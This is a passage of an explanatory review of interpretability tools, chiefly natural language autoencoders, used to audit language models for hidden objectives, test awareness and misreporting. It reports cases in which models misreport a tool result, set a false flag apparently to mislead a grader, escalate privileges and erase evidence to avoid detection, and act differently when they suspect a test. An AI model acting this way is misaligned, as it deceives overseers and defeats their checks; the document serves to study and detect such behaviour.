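| Only the first stage, with the made-up documents | No benefit, because searching is enough | No reliable benefit |
| All stages | More wins | No reliable benefit |

Auditors did better with the first stage alone than with all the data. When they had all the data, they tended to assume the problem came from the later stages and searched there. With only the first stage, they soon searched for "reward model" and found the documents.

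The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In earlier work, auditors had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the made-up documents. Here the researchers trained both the autoencoder and the NLA on general text, but the NLA still had an advantage. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned about the made-up study.

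Given Li and colleagues' results, the verbalizer could have detected chocolate in the activation and drawn on its own training to call it a "known bias", even if the target model wasn't representing reward models at that moment. This may not matter much to an auditor. The verbalizer is a copy of the target and learned from the same documents, so its answer would still reveal what the target has learned. But the answer would not faithfully describe the activation.

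There is some evidence that the verbalizer did read the activation. The researchers also trained NLAs at a later layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and these often mentioned particular habits but never the reward model. Earlier research had likewise found features for reward-model bias near the middle of the model but not at later layers. A verbalizer that relied only on memory should have mentioned reward models at both layers. A better test would use a verbalizer made from the original Haiku, as Torrielli and colleagues did with their secret words.

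The researchers placed the NLA near the middle of the model because others had already located the relevant feature there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have that information, and an NLA at the depth where Anthropic usually trains them would have missed the objective. The NLA mainly helped auditors connect the odd habits they had already found in the model, and didn't help them find more. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and treats the results cautiously.

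### Better recipes and longer training

To address this problem, Bazzani and Mossing tried reading more than one layer, along with three other changes. Their standard NLA for Qwen3-8B reads layer 24. For six secret words, including "moon" and "flag", it found the word more often when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer, although it had never trained on one. They therefore trained an NLA that reads 28 layers at once but reconstructs only layer 24. It was better than the standard NLA at finding these words and at noticing concepts they had injected at layer 12, and did about as well on other tests.

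The second change adds a weighted average of the activations at all earlier tokens. This helped with the period of a text, which is easier to judge from a whole passage than from one word, but made little difference elsewhere.

For the third change, Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded true claims and penalised false ones during 50 extra rounds at the end of training. The NLA's claims about the text became substantially more accurate, but it lost some sensitivity to injected concepts. When the researchers applied the same reward throughout training, the NLA learned to make vague claims, which are less often false but also less useful. For example, the standard version wrongly placed a Korean language programme at "UC Berkeley" and "Loyola Chicago", while the version rewarded throughout training described a "likely university setting".

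The fourth change reduces the compute NLAs need on long transcripts by averaging the activations of up to 256 neighbouring tokens and describing the average. This works better when the model spreads the information over many tokens. Secret words appeared mostly at the token that opens the model's reply, so averaging diluted them. Averaging helped in tasks where Qwen had made up a missing fact, such as the status of a licence, without admitting it. Signs of the invention, such as the phrase "mock license records", were about equally likely to appear anywhere in the invented passage, so averaging made them easier to find until the window became longer than the passage.

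Another NLA variant, which is given the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, shows how text inversion can arise. It copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version, and reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 0.8. But a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached 0.64. An NLA could therefore get most of the variant's score by repeating what the model had just read. So far, the copying hasn't noticeably harmed the variant's results on the auditing tests.

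Training for longer did not always help. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs, three for each of four recipes, over 500 rounds. Every test score improved greatly in the first 100 rounds. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at finding secret words and injected concepts. But they got worse at judging the period of a text and at naming the method Qwen had used to solve a math problem, even though reconstruction kept improving.

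With every recipe, two scores stayed flat after the early gains. One was for guessing a blogger's age, which is hard even for Opus. The other was for a test in which the researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. If Qwen got the last question wrong, the NLA's description had to show whether the mark caused the error. The researchers knew whether it had because they had also asked Qwen the question without the mark. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

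The scores probably decline for a different reason. Naming a mathematical method may improve the reconstruction less than another detail about the text, so the verbalizer gradually replaces the method's name with that detail. If so, developers who stop training when FVE levels off may end up with a worse auditing tool than an earlier version. It would be better to track several auditing tests and choose the version that scores best on them.

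### From planted secrets to ordinary training

Tests with planted secrets show that translators can report information that appears nowhere in the input text. It is less clear how often translators would find information a model learned in ordinary training, because planting a secret may make it unusually easy to read.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted facts, habits or secret words. The researchers ran random web pages through each finetuned model and the original model, and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. The pages were unrelated to what the finetuned model had learned, but the difference still revealed it. When the researchers added this difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, the model responded to a request for a joke about a physicist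 with text about cake. An agent that could see such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

The researchers suspect that the model overfitted, learning to represent one subject all the time because every training example concerned it. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, though it sometimes made the model learn the intended lesson less well. Ordinary training covers many subjects and probably leaves no such constant signal. Subtracting activations may therefore work much better on these test models than on a commercial one.

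As a precaution, some studies mix general conversation into the training data. It made up 90% of the data for the secret-word models that Karvonen and colleagues used, and half of the data for the models they trained to give bad advice. On the bad-advice models, both the activation oracle and the Activation Difference Lens averaged 2 out of 5, meaning that the agent identified the subject of the training but not that anything was wrong with the advice. The same two tools averaged above 3 in the October 2026 study of activation differences. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that narrow training makes secrets easier to find. Karvonen and colleagues add that real training changes a model in many ways at once, while their test models differ from the originals in only a few.

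A translator can also stop working when its target model is trained much further. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B worked well on the secret-word versions of that model. On Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code, its reconstructions were too poor for the NLA to be usable. An auditor would need to train a new NLA, probably from a copy of the changed model, and would again have to ask whose knowledge the descriptions express.

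Researchers also know what they planted, so they can search thousands of descriptions for "moon" and ignore everything else. An auditor who doesn't know the secret has to decide which claims to pursue in the same descriptions, including the false names and invented quotations. A hit rate of 20%, though impressive to someone who knows the answer, may therefore be of little use to an auditor who can't tell the hits from the misses. The auditing game is more realistic in this respect, since the auditor had to reach a conclusion without knowing the answer. Auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded at most 15% of the time.

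Failures on planted secrets are therefore more informative than successes. A tool that misses a secret that training has made unusually prominent will probably miss a subtler one, but finding the prominent secret doesn't show that the tool can find subtler ones.

Bazzani and Mossing's questions about age, period and native language are closer to the real problem, because Qwen learned to recognise these things in ordinary training and the researchers still had the correct answers. But the questions concern the author of a text, not the model's own aims. Karvonen and other colleagues later studied naturally occurring behaviour and found that NLAs and similar tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting how a model would respond to an edited prompt.

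## Tests by changing the model and by predicting its behaviour

A translator that finds a planted secret shows that the target model contains the information, but not that the model uses it. To test a claim about what an activation does, researchers usually change the activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the translator's description predicts. They can also leave the model unchanged and test whether the description helps an observer predict what the model will do when its input changes. Both kinds of test check whether the description is faithful to the model's computation, not just to what the activation contains.

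### The case for intervening

Observation alone often can't identify a cause. Ordinary photographs can't show whether the sanctuary's network sends a husky outdoors because of its breed or its coat. To find out, researchers can change only the part of the activation that encodes the coat and see whether the decision changes.

In the best-known example, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They drew an attribution graph, a diagram showing which internal features contributed to others and to the output. The graph showed a route through Texas to "Austin", but this was only a hypothesis until the researchers swapped the Texas feature for a California one and Claude answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had been a by-product that didn't influence the answer, the answer should have stayed the same.

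The graph describes Claude only indirectly, through a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute network that researchers train to imitate the original but build so that they can inspect its parts. Šekrst and Geld point out that a substitute can produce the same outputs through different computations. The intervention reduces this worry because Claude itself answered "Sacramento", but the features that the researchers changed still belonged to the substitute. Each graph also covers only a single prompt and takes a great deal of human work.

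### Editing "rabbit" to "mouse"

An NLA makes interventions much easier to set up, because its reconstructor can turn any edited description into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus normally ends the next line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests the model plans its rhyme before starting the line.

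The researchers tested this in four steps:

1. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, which gave two activations, ĥ_orig and ĥ_edit.
3. They subtracted one from the other to get a direction, Δ = ĥ_edit − ĥ_orig.
4. They added this direction to the model's own activation h at the line break and let the model continue.

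The formula for the last step is

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the size of the change relative to the activation. For example, if h is (3, 4), its length is 5. With α = 0.5 and Δ = (0, 0.1), the formula adds (0, 2.5). It would add exactly the same if Δ were (0, 10). So an edit that barely moves the reconstruction can still give the model a large push.

When α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

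The researchers also tried direct patching, which replaces the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, rescaled to the original length. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5, where they used an NLA for the layer in which earlier research had located the planning. The Opus NLA may therefore read the wrong layer for this purpose. The plan could also be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction could be too imprecise.

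A reconstructed activation can have a small overall error and still lack what drives the model's behaviour. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) trained small modules to edit a model's activations as if its prompt had been different. Some modules were trained to match the activations that the other prompt would have produced, and others to match the resulting output. On a DeepSeek model, the activation-trained modules matched the activations better but closed only 20.4% of the gap in output, compared with 47.8% for the output-trained modules. On a Gemma model, the activation-trained modules could make the output match worse than no edit.

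### Editing "reward" to "penalty"

The edited description of the couplet contained the word "mouse", so the steering might just have made that word more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the edit didn't name the answer. The system prompt, which holds a developer's instructions to the model, contained a line of code that rewards even numbers. The user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the line of code, it always gave an odd number.

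The NLA's descriptions mentioned that even numbers earn a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the activation at the end of the line of code. They averaged the differences and added the average at that token only. They did this ten times, with new descriptions each time. The share of odd answers rose more than when they added a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The researchers conclude that the descriptions capture what the model believes about its situation before it chooses a number.

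The setting is fragile. Small details of the prompt affect whether Opus gives even numbers, and the researchers report that the experiment doesn't seem to work on the public version of the model. The random vector is also a weak control, since almost any meaningful direction might affect the answer more than a random one does.

### A changed belief or an added instruction

Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading of the reward experiment. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if its prompt had stated that even numbers earn a penalty. The experiment would then show that the altered state affects which number the model chooses, but not that the state is a belief. The state could equally be a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

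This objection applies to more than the word "belief". Suppose a researcher adds "thick coat" to the activation for a greyhound, and the sanctuary's network sends the dog outdoors. This shows that the network responds to coat thickness, but not that the translator had described the greyhound's original activation correctly. The change might have worked just as well if that description had been nonsense.

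A later study, *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), has better controls but leaves this question open. Vitenko trained an NLA for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. While solving maths problems, the model often checks its work in a paragraph that begins with "Wait". The last paragraph of each NLA description predicts what the model will write next. Vitenko replaced it with a stock prediction, either that the model would express doubt or that it would continue with the solution. Vitenko then scaled the resulting difference to a quarter of the activation's length and added it to the model once, at a paragraph break. The table shows how often the next paragraph opened with doubt.

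| What the model had originally done at the break | No edit | Doubt edit | Continue edit | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued with the solution | 8.8% | 35.1% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Written "Wait" | 96.5% | 96.7% | 74.2% | 94.1% |

Each edit moved the model in the direction its words suggest, and the two edits were the same size, so their meaning evidently mattered. Adding an average of the "continue" edits at paragraph breaks throughout the model's reasoning also shortened its output by 45.8% on a standard set of school maths problems and reduced accuracy by only 0.82 percentage points, so the method is useful for controlling a model. But every edit used the same stock text, and Vitenko didn't test whether that text would steer the model equally well without the rest of the NLA's description. If it would, the results are evidence that the reconstructor translates English into activations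 correctly, not that the verbalizer describes activations correctly.

### How to separate the readings

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) provide a good template for such a test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, though their work doesn't involve NLAs. They trained a language model to track a puzzle through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the model's activations but left the written text unchanged. If the model used the bit, it should apply the next move to the altered state.

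It did so 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for control edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match. An edit that only pushed the model towards one answer would not have had this effect.

Ordinary steering gave different results. Shih and colleagues tested vectors that make one model put verbs into the past tense and another translate English into Spanish. These vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change in activation when the model does the task naturally. Shrunk to the natural size, they had almost no effect. Transplanting the activation from a run in which the model was doing the task did not help either. The model that changed tenses also responded at least as strongly to three other meaningful directions of the same length, but much less to a random one. So when an edit has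 a stronger effect than a random vector, as the reward edit did, that is weak evidence that the model responds to the edit's particular meaning. These results cover one task and one layer in each model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there.

Three changes to the reward experiment would help to separate the readings:

- Write a description by hand, without access to the activation, and make the same edit from "reward" to "penalty". If this steers Opus equally well, the success of the original edit is no evidence for the NLA's description.
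- Delete the part of the activation that supposedly records the reward and add nothing. If Opus returns to odd numbers, that part was helping to produce the even ones. An explanation in terms of added content can't account for this result.
- Keep the edit but instruct Opus to get the lowest score it can. If Opus uses the altered information about the reward, it should now prefer even numbers. If the edit only creates a tendency towards odd numbers, it should still give odd ones.

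The edits should also be about as large as the natural difference between a prompt that rewards even numbers and one that penalises them. Even then, the experiment could not distinguish a belief about the reward from a record of the instructions, because both would lead to the same answers. But an auditor who wants to know whether the reward is driving the model's choice may not need that distinction.

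### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Interventions test one claim at a time. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead measured whether translators help explain thousands of naturally occurring behaviours in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They could not directly observe the true causes, so they judged an explanation by whether it helps predict how the model will respond to an edited prompt.

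Their pipeline, CHIVE, finds and investigates such behaviours automatically:

1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting this behaviour.
3. An Opus agent proposes possible causes and tests them with about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the target model answers 30 more times, and another model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
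4. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

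Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 points and as false if the change was no more than 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims are plausible, because the agent had chosen to test each one. The researchers also removed claims that had vague causes, involved edits that changed several things at once or relied on results they couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

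A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use a translator up to five times, either by questioning an activation oracle or by choosing up to 32 tokens at a time and reading the NLA's descriptions or the labels of the most active sparse-autoencoder features. The researchers didn't let it edit prompts or activations, because then it could have run the experiment instead of predicting the result.

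The table gives the probability that a predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With an NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

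No translator improved on the transcript, and the NLA and the sparse autoencoder made Gemini considerably worse. The results were similar for Qwen3-8B. More tool calls didn't help, nor did an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 tried to improve the prompts and settings. In a further test on Qwen3-8B with written reasoning, the tools didn't help even on the claims where the transcript had left the predictor unsure, so they didn't fail simply because the transcript was too good to beat.

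### Why the translators didn't help

What the predictors read did affect their answers. The NLA changed Opus's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect". Opus's accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor therefore wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

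The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but almost never connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues looked for explicit statements that one caused the other and found them for only three of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. Searching the descriptions of every token, not just those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the transcript. A description can therefore be true of an activation without helping to explain the behaviour.

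The researchers acknowledge several limits. Anyone who can query the model could try the edited prompt, so the test is a proxy for harder questions, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced a model. It includes only behaviours that a clean edit to the prompt can explain. Nobody knows the best possible score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. All three tools read activations, but the causal link may be visible only in the model's weights or in how its parts interact. The link might also be present in the activations, and finding it might require better tools or better use of the existing ones.

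Some researchers recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them, and this test doesn't measure how useful they are for that. In a separate test, Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models descriptions of four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with NLAs, including the planned rhyme. The descriptions left out the causes. For each behaviour, both models included the reported cause in their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. An auditor who already has a specific behaviour to explain may therefore need more help choosing between hypotheses than coming up with them.

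### Why planted secrets are easier

The same kinds of tool do help to find planted secrets, where an auditor can succeed by looking for something out of place. If the descriptions mention "moon" and the prompt doesn't, the word probably comes from the model's training, as the hidden objective in the auditing game did. By contrast, the names "max" and "min" appear in the transcript among many other details that might have caused Gemma's mistake. The predictor needs to know which one did, and the descriptions don't include that information.

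Denamganaï formalises this argument. By his definitions, a monitor that reads activations can outperform a transcript monitor only on information that is in the activations but not in the input. Planted secrets meet this condition. Translators can still help with natural behaviour, because ordinary training also leaves information in a model that the prompt doesn't contain. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, Gemma misread some code because of an association it had apparently memorised. The NLA's descriptions repeated this association and ignored the surrounding code, which led the predictor to the right answer about Gemma's behaviour.

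### Models' explanations of their own answers

Predictors have had more success with explanations that models write themselves. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. The questions in a pair usually differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age. Five other models saw a tested model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, with and without seeing its explanation.

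The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

where A is the predictors' accuracy with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, for example, the gain is 0.04/0.20, or 20%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. The gain varied by subject, from an average of 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong.

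Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped almost as much. A model's own explanation was better by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. Mayne and colleagues take this difference as evidence that models know some things about themselves that outsiders don't, though most of the benefit apparently doesn't require such knowledge.

The test measures whether an explanation conveys a rule that predicts the model's answers, not whether the model followed that rule internally, so the keeper's rule about northern breeds could score well. The questions were also unusually simple. Each had two possible answers and usually a short list of facts, so an explanation only had to indicate which facts mattered.

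This advantage disappeared on naturally occurring behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave predictors two Qwen models' explanations of their own odd behaviour, and the predictors did no better than with the transcript alone. This held for five predictors, from the small Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, so the difference from the earlier study probably isn't due to stronger predictors. The researchers suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. CHIVE also selects for unexpected behaviour, where a model's usual account of its reasons may be least reliable.

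Training the Qwen models to explain such behaviour helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. This worked much better, but a different model trained on the same examples did equally well, so they found no sign that the models had special knowledge of themselves.

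These results don't show that a model's own explanations are better than a translator's. Neither helped on the naturally occurring behaviours. A fairer comparison would give Mayne and colleagues' predictors an NLA's descriptions instead of the model's explanations and measure the gain on the same questions.

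## Translators in audits of deployed models

Before releasing a model, its developer audits it for unwanted behaviour and tries to find the cause. Nobody has planted a secret in the model, so there is no known answer to check the findings against. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in its audits of two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and has kept using them on later ones.

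### Why Opus 4.6 answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to study one prompt that mentioned vodka and got a Russian answer. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the word to "champagne", which suggests that "vodka" wasn't the trigger.

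According to the descriptions, Opus had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. The researchers then counted references to languages in the descriptions of five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the answer, starting well before the answer itself. They almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbalizer wasn't just naming languages at random.

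Because the references often appeared before any plausible cue, the researchers suspected faulty training data, perhaps foreign-language prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the responses. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

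The training data are good independent evidence because they don't depend on what the verbalizer writes. Retraining the model without them would be a stronger test, since the switching should then stop. Even that would not confirm the wording of the descriptions, because Opus might have learned that certain English phrasings go with Russian answers without representing anything about the user.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine a question to an activation oracle that would have led to the same discovery. That seems overstated, because a Russian answer is a reason to ask the oracle which language the model expects the user to speak. But an auditor might not have thought to ask that question about the early tokens, which gave the most useful clue.

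In another case, Opus repeatedly calculated 24 but gave 48 as its answer. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised maths problems with wrong answers, and they report that the NLA helped them trace the behaviour to its training data.

### A tool result that Opus ignored

An automated audit found that Opus 4.6 sometimes disregarded a tool's output when it was wrong or surprising. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt told Opus that users couldn't see tool outputs and that it should report results accurately. Opus answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492.

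The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had computed 491 before calling the tool and then reverted to this stored answer. They mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect only at the token where Opus misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

They checked this explanation with an attribution graph, the kind of diagram that showed Claude's reasoning steps from Dallas to Austin. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus read the problem. When Opus wrote its answer, these features outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool's output. The graph therefore supports the claim about a stored answer. It also shows that Opus took the tool result into account but gave it less weight.

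Whether Opus meant to deceive anyone matters more for safety, but the graph doesn't show it. The researchers' reading depends on deception being absent from the earlier descriptions. An NLA can easily leave out something that barely affects reconstruction, so their reading of Opus's intent is less certain than the arithmetic.

### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

During training, Mythos Preview received a task with an instruction not to use macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. Its written reasoning and output never mentioned a grader, but the NLA's descriptions did, and they presented the variable as a trick to mislead the grader.

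Anyone who reads the script can see that the variable is false. The NLA adds the motive, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe no separate check of that motive on Mythos Preview. Their odd-number experiment used Opus 4.6, whose answers changed when "reward" was changed to "penalty" in the descriptions. This makes it more believable that a Claude model would respond to a grader without mentioning it, but it can't show what Mythos Preview was doing. Mythos Preview might instead have added the variable carelessly, because a script that followed the instruction would have contained something like it. A developer would want to know which explanation is right, because carelessness and deception call for different remedies.

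Bazzani and Mossing describe a second case, in which an early version of Mythos Preview devised an exploit to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model removed the evidence to avoid detection and deliberately made parts of the exploit look innocuous. The model's actions fit the NLA's account better here than in the macro case, though coding agents also delete files to tidy up.

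### Measuring suspicion of a test

An NLA's description of the blackmail test scenario as "constructed" raised the question of how often Opus 4.6 suspects a test without writing so. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, skipping tool calls, and translated the activation at each one. An automated grader decided whether each description referred to a test or benchmark. If any of the 50 did, they counted the model as aware in that transcript. Two of the researchers labeled 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader's labels matched theirs on 97%.

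It was difficult to separate awareness of a test from a mere description of the task. "This is a safety evaluation context" counted as awareness, while "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" did count, because GPQA is a well-known benchmark of science questions. The score therefore covers recognition of a familiar benchmark as well as suspicion of a safety test, although a model that merely recognises a chemistry benchmark has little reason to behave better than usual, while one that suspects a safety test does.

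The researchers applied this measure to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on ten of them, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. The model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

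The 5% threshold comes from a small sample. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, the method flagged two, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this rate as the approximate noise level, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. A score just above 5% therefore proves little by itself, although the lower rate on Claude.ai suggests that the noise is at the bottom of that range.

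The researchers tried to validate the score in three ways. Nobody can observe whether Opus suspects a test, so they varied conditions that should make it more or less suspicious. They compared tests with real use, added or subtracted their direction for awareness of being tested, and had Claude rewrite test prompts to look more realistic. For example, Claude turned a formal question about a chemical spectrum into a casual message from someone who had just run the measurement in a lab.

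### Suspicion, or artificial-looking text

The score moved as predicted each time. Šekrst and Geld object that it would have moved the same way if the measured state tracked artificial prompts, benchmark formatting or anything else that sets tests apart from real use.

| What the researchers changed | Result | How a state that tracks artificial text could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests compared with real use | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, low on real use | Tests often look less natural than real requests |
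| Steering towards or away from awareness | Rose or fell accordingly on all six tests | The direction may include whatever the model associates with tests |
| More realistic prompts | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, though several differences were within noise | The rewriting removes artificial features |

The objection is convincing for the rewritten prompts, because the rewriting changes the features that Šekrst and Geld have in mind. It is less convincing for the comparison with real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful requests or jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Many jailbreaks are contrived, so a state that responded to any contrived text should have raised the scores on real use, but they were low throughout. However, jailbreaks may look artificial in a different way from benchmarks.

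Steering towards awareness gives only weak evidence that Opus had formed a suspicion by itself. The researchers added the direction at every layer, so the activation that the NLA translated already contained it. The result does show that the verbalizer can detect such a direction.

Steering away from awareness is more informative, because it reduced descriptions that had appeared without steering. The researchers also re-examined nine alignment tests from the original audit. Six had shown almost no awareness of either kind. On the other three, the NLA score and the model's written suspicions both fell steadily as the steering grew stronger. So the state behind the descriptions is apparently related to the one that leads Opus to write that it may be in a test. Formatting alone can't easily explain this result, though the result doesn't settle whether to call the state a belief.

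A more direct experiment would vary a prompt's style separately from the evidence that it belongs to a test. Researchers could give the model clumsy, artificial prompts from real users, and natural-looking prompts with convincing evidence that they belong to a test. If the score depended on the evidence and not the style, the objection would be much weaker.

An auditor may care more about whether an internal state changes a model's behaviour than about what the state is. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, discusses an audit in which Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from awareness of being tested. Misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. If the steering affected behaviour only by reducing that awareness, the model's good results in the unmodified test depended partly on it. A translator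 can suggest that such a state is present, but the team had to intervene to test whether it affected behaviour.

### Why the score is only relative

A response counts toward the score if even one of 50 sampled descriptions mentions a test, a threshold that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call arbitrary. A score of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time, or that it considers a test 20% likely. The score also depends on how many tokens are sampled. Suppose a response has 4,000 tokens, and descriptions at 20 of them would mention a test. A random sample of 50 tokens has about a 22% chance of including at least one of those 20. With 200 tokens the chance is about 64%, although the model hasn't changed. Longer responses also lower the score if the suspicion is confined to a few tokens.

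The NLA score was badly off in the blackmail test, where it was lower than the rate at which Opus openly wrote that it suspected a test. The researchers blame this partly on sampling, since the written suspicion takes up a small part of a response of several thousand tokens. But the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to that suspicion didn't mention a test either, so the NLA missed something that anyone could read in the transcript. The researchers recommend using the score only to compare evaluations or conditions.

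Auditors could also ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the model might work out the answer only when asked, and that a deceptive model might lie. Results from the UK AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 5 illustrate the first problem. They appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report it published with the model. Unprompted, Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of runs. When the institute asked it to tell real transcripts from synthetic imitations, it was right 95% of the time. It could evidently recognise tests far more often than it mentioned them, but neither figure measures how often it had a test in mind while working.

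The researchers suggest that a verbalizer may be honest even when the target model is not, because training rewards the verbalizer for encoding the activation fully. Šekrst and Geld reply that a verbalizer with no reason to lie can still be wrong about what an internal state does.

### How audits use translators now

Anthropic listed activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features among the tools it tried in the Opus 4.6 audit. By November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing were describing NLAs as commonly used in audits before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, researchers used them to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned.

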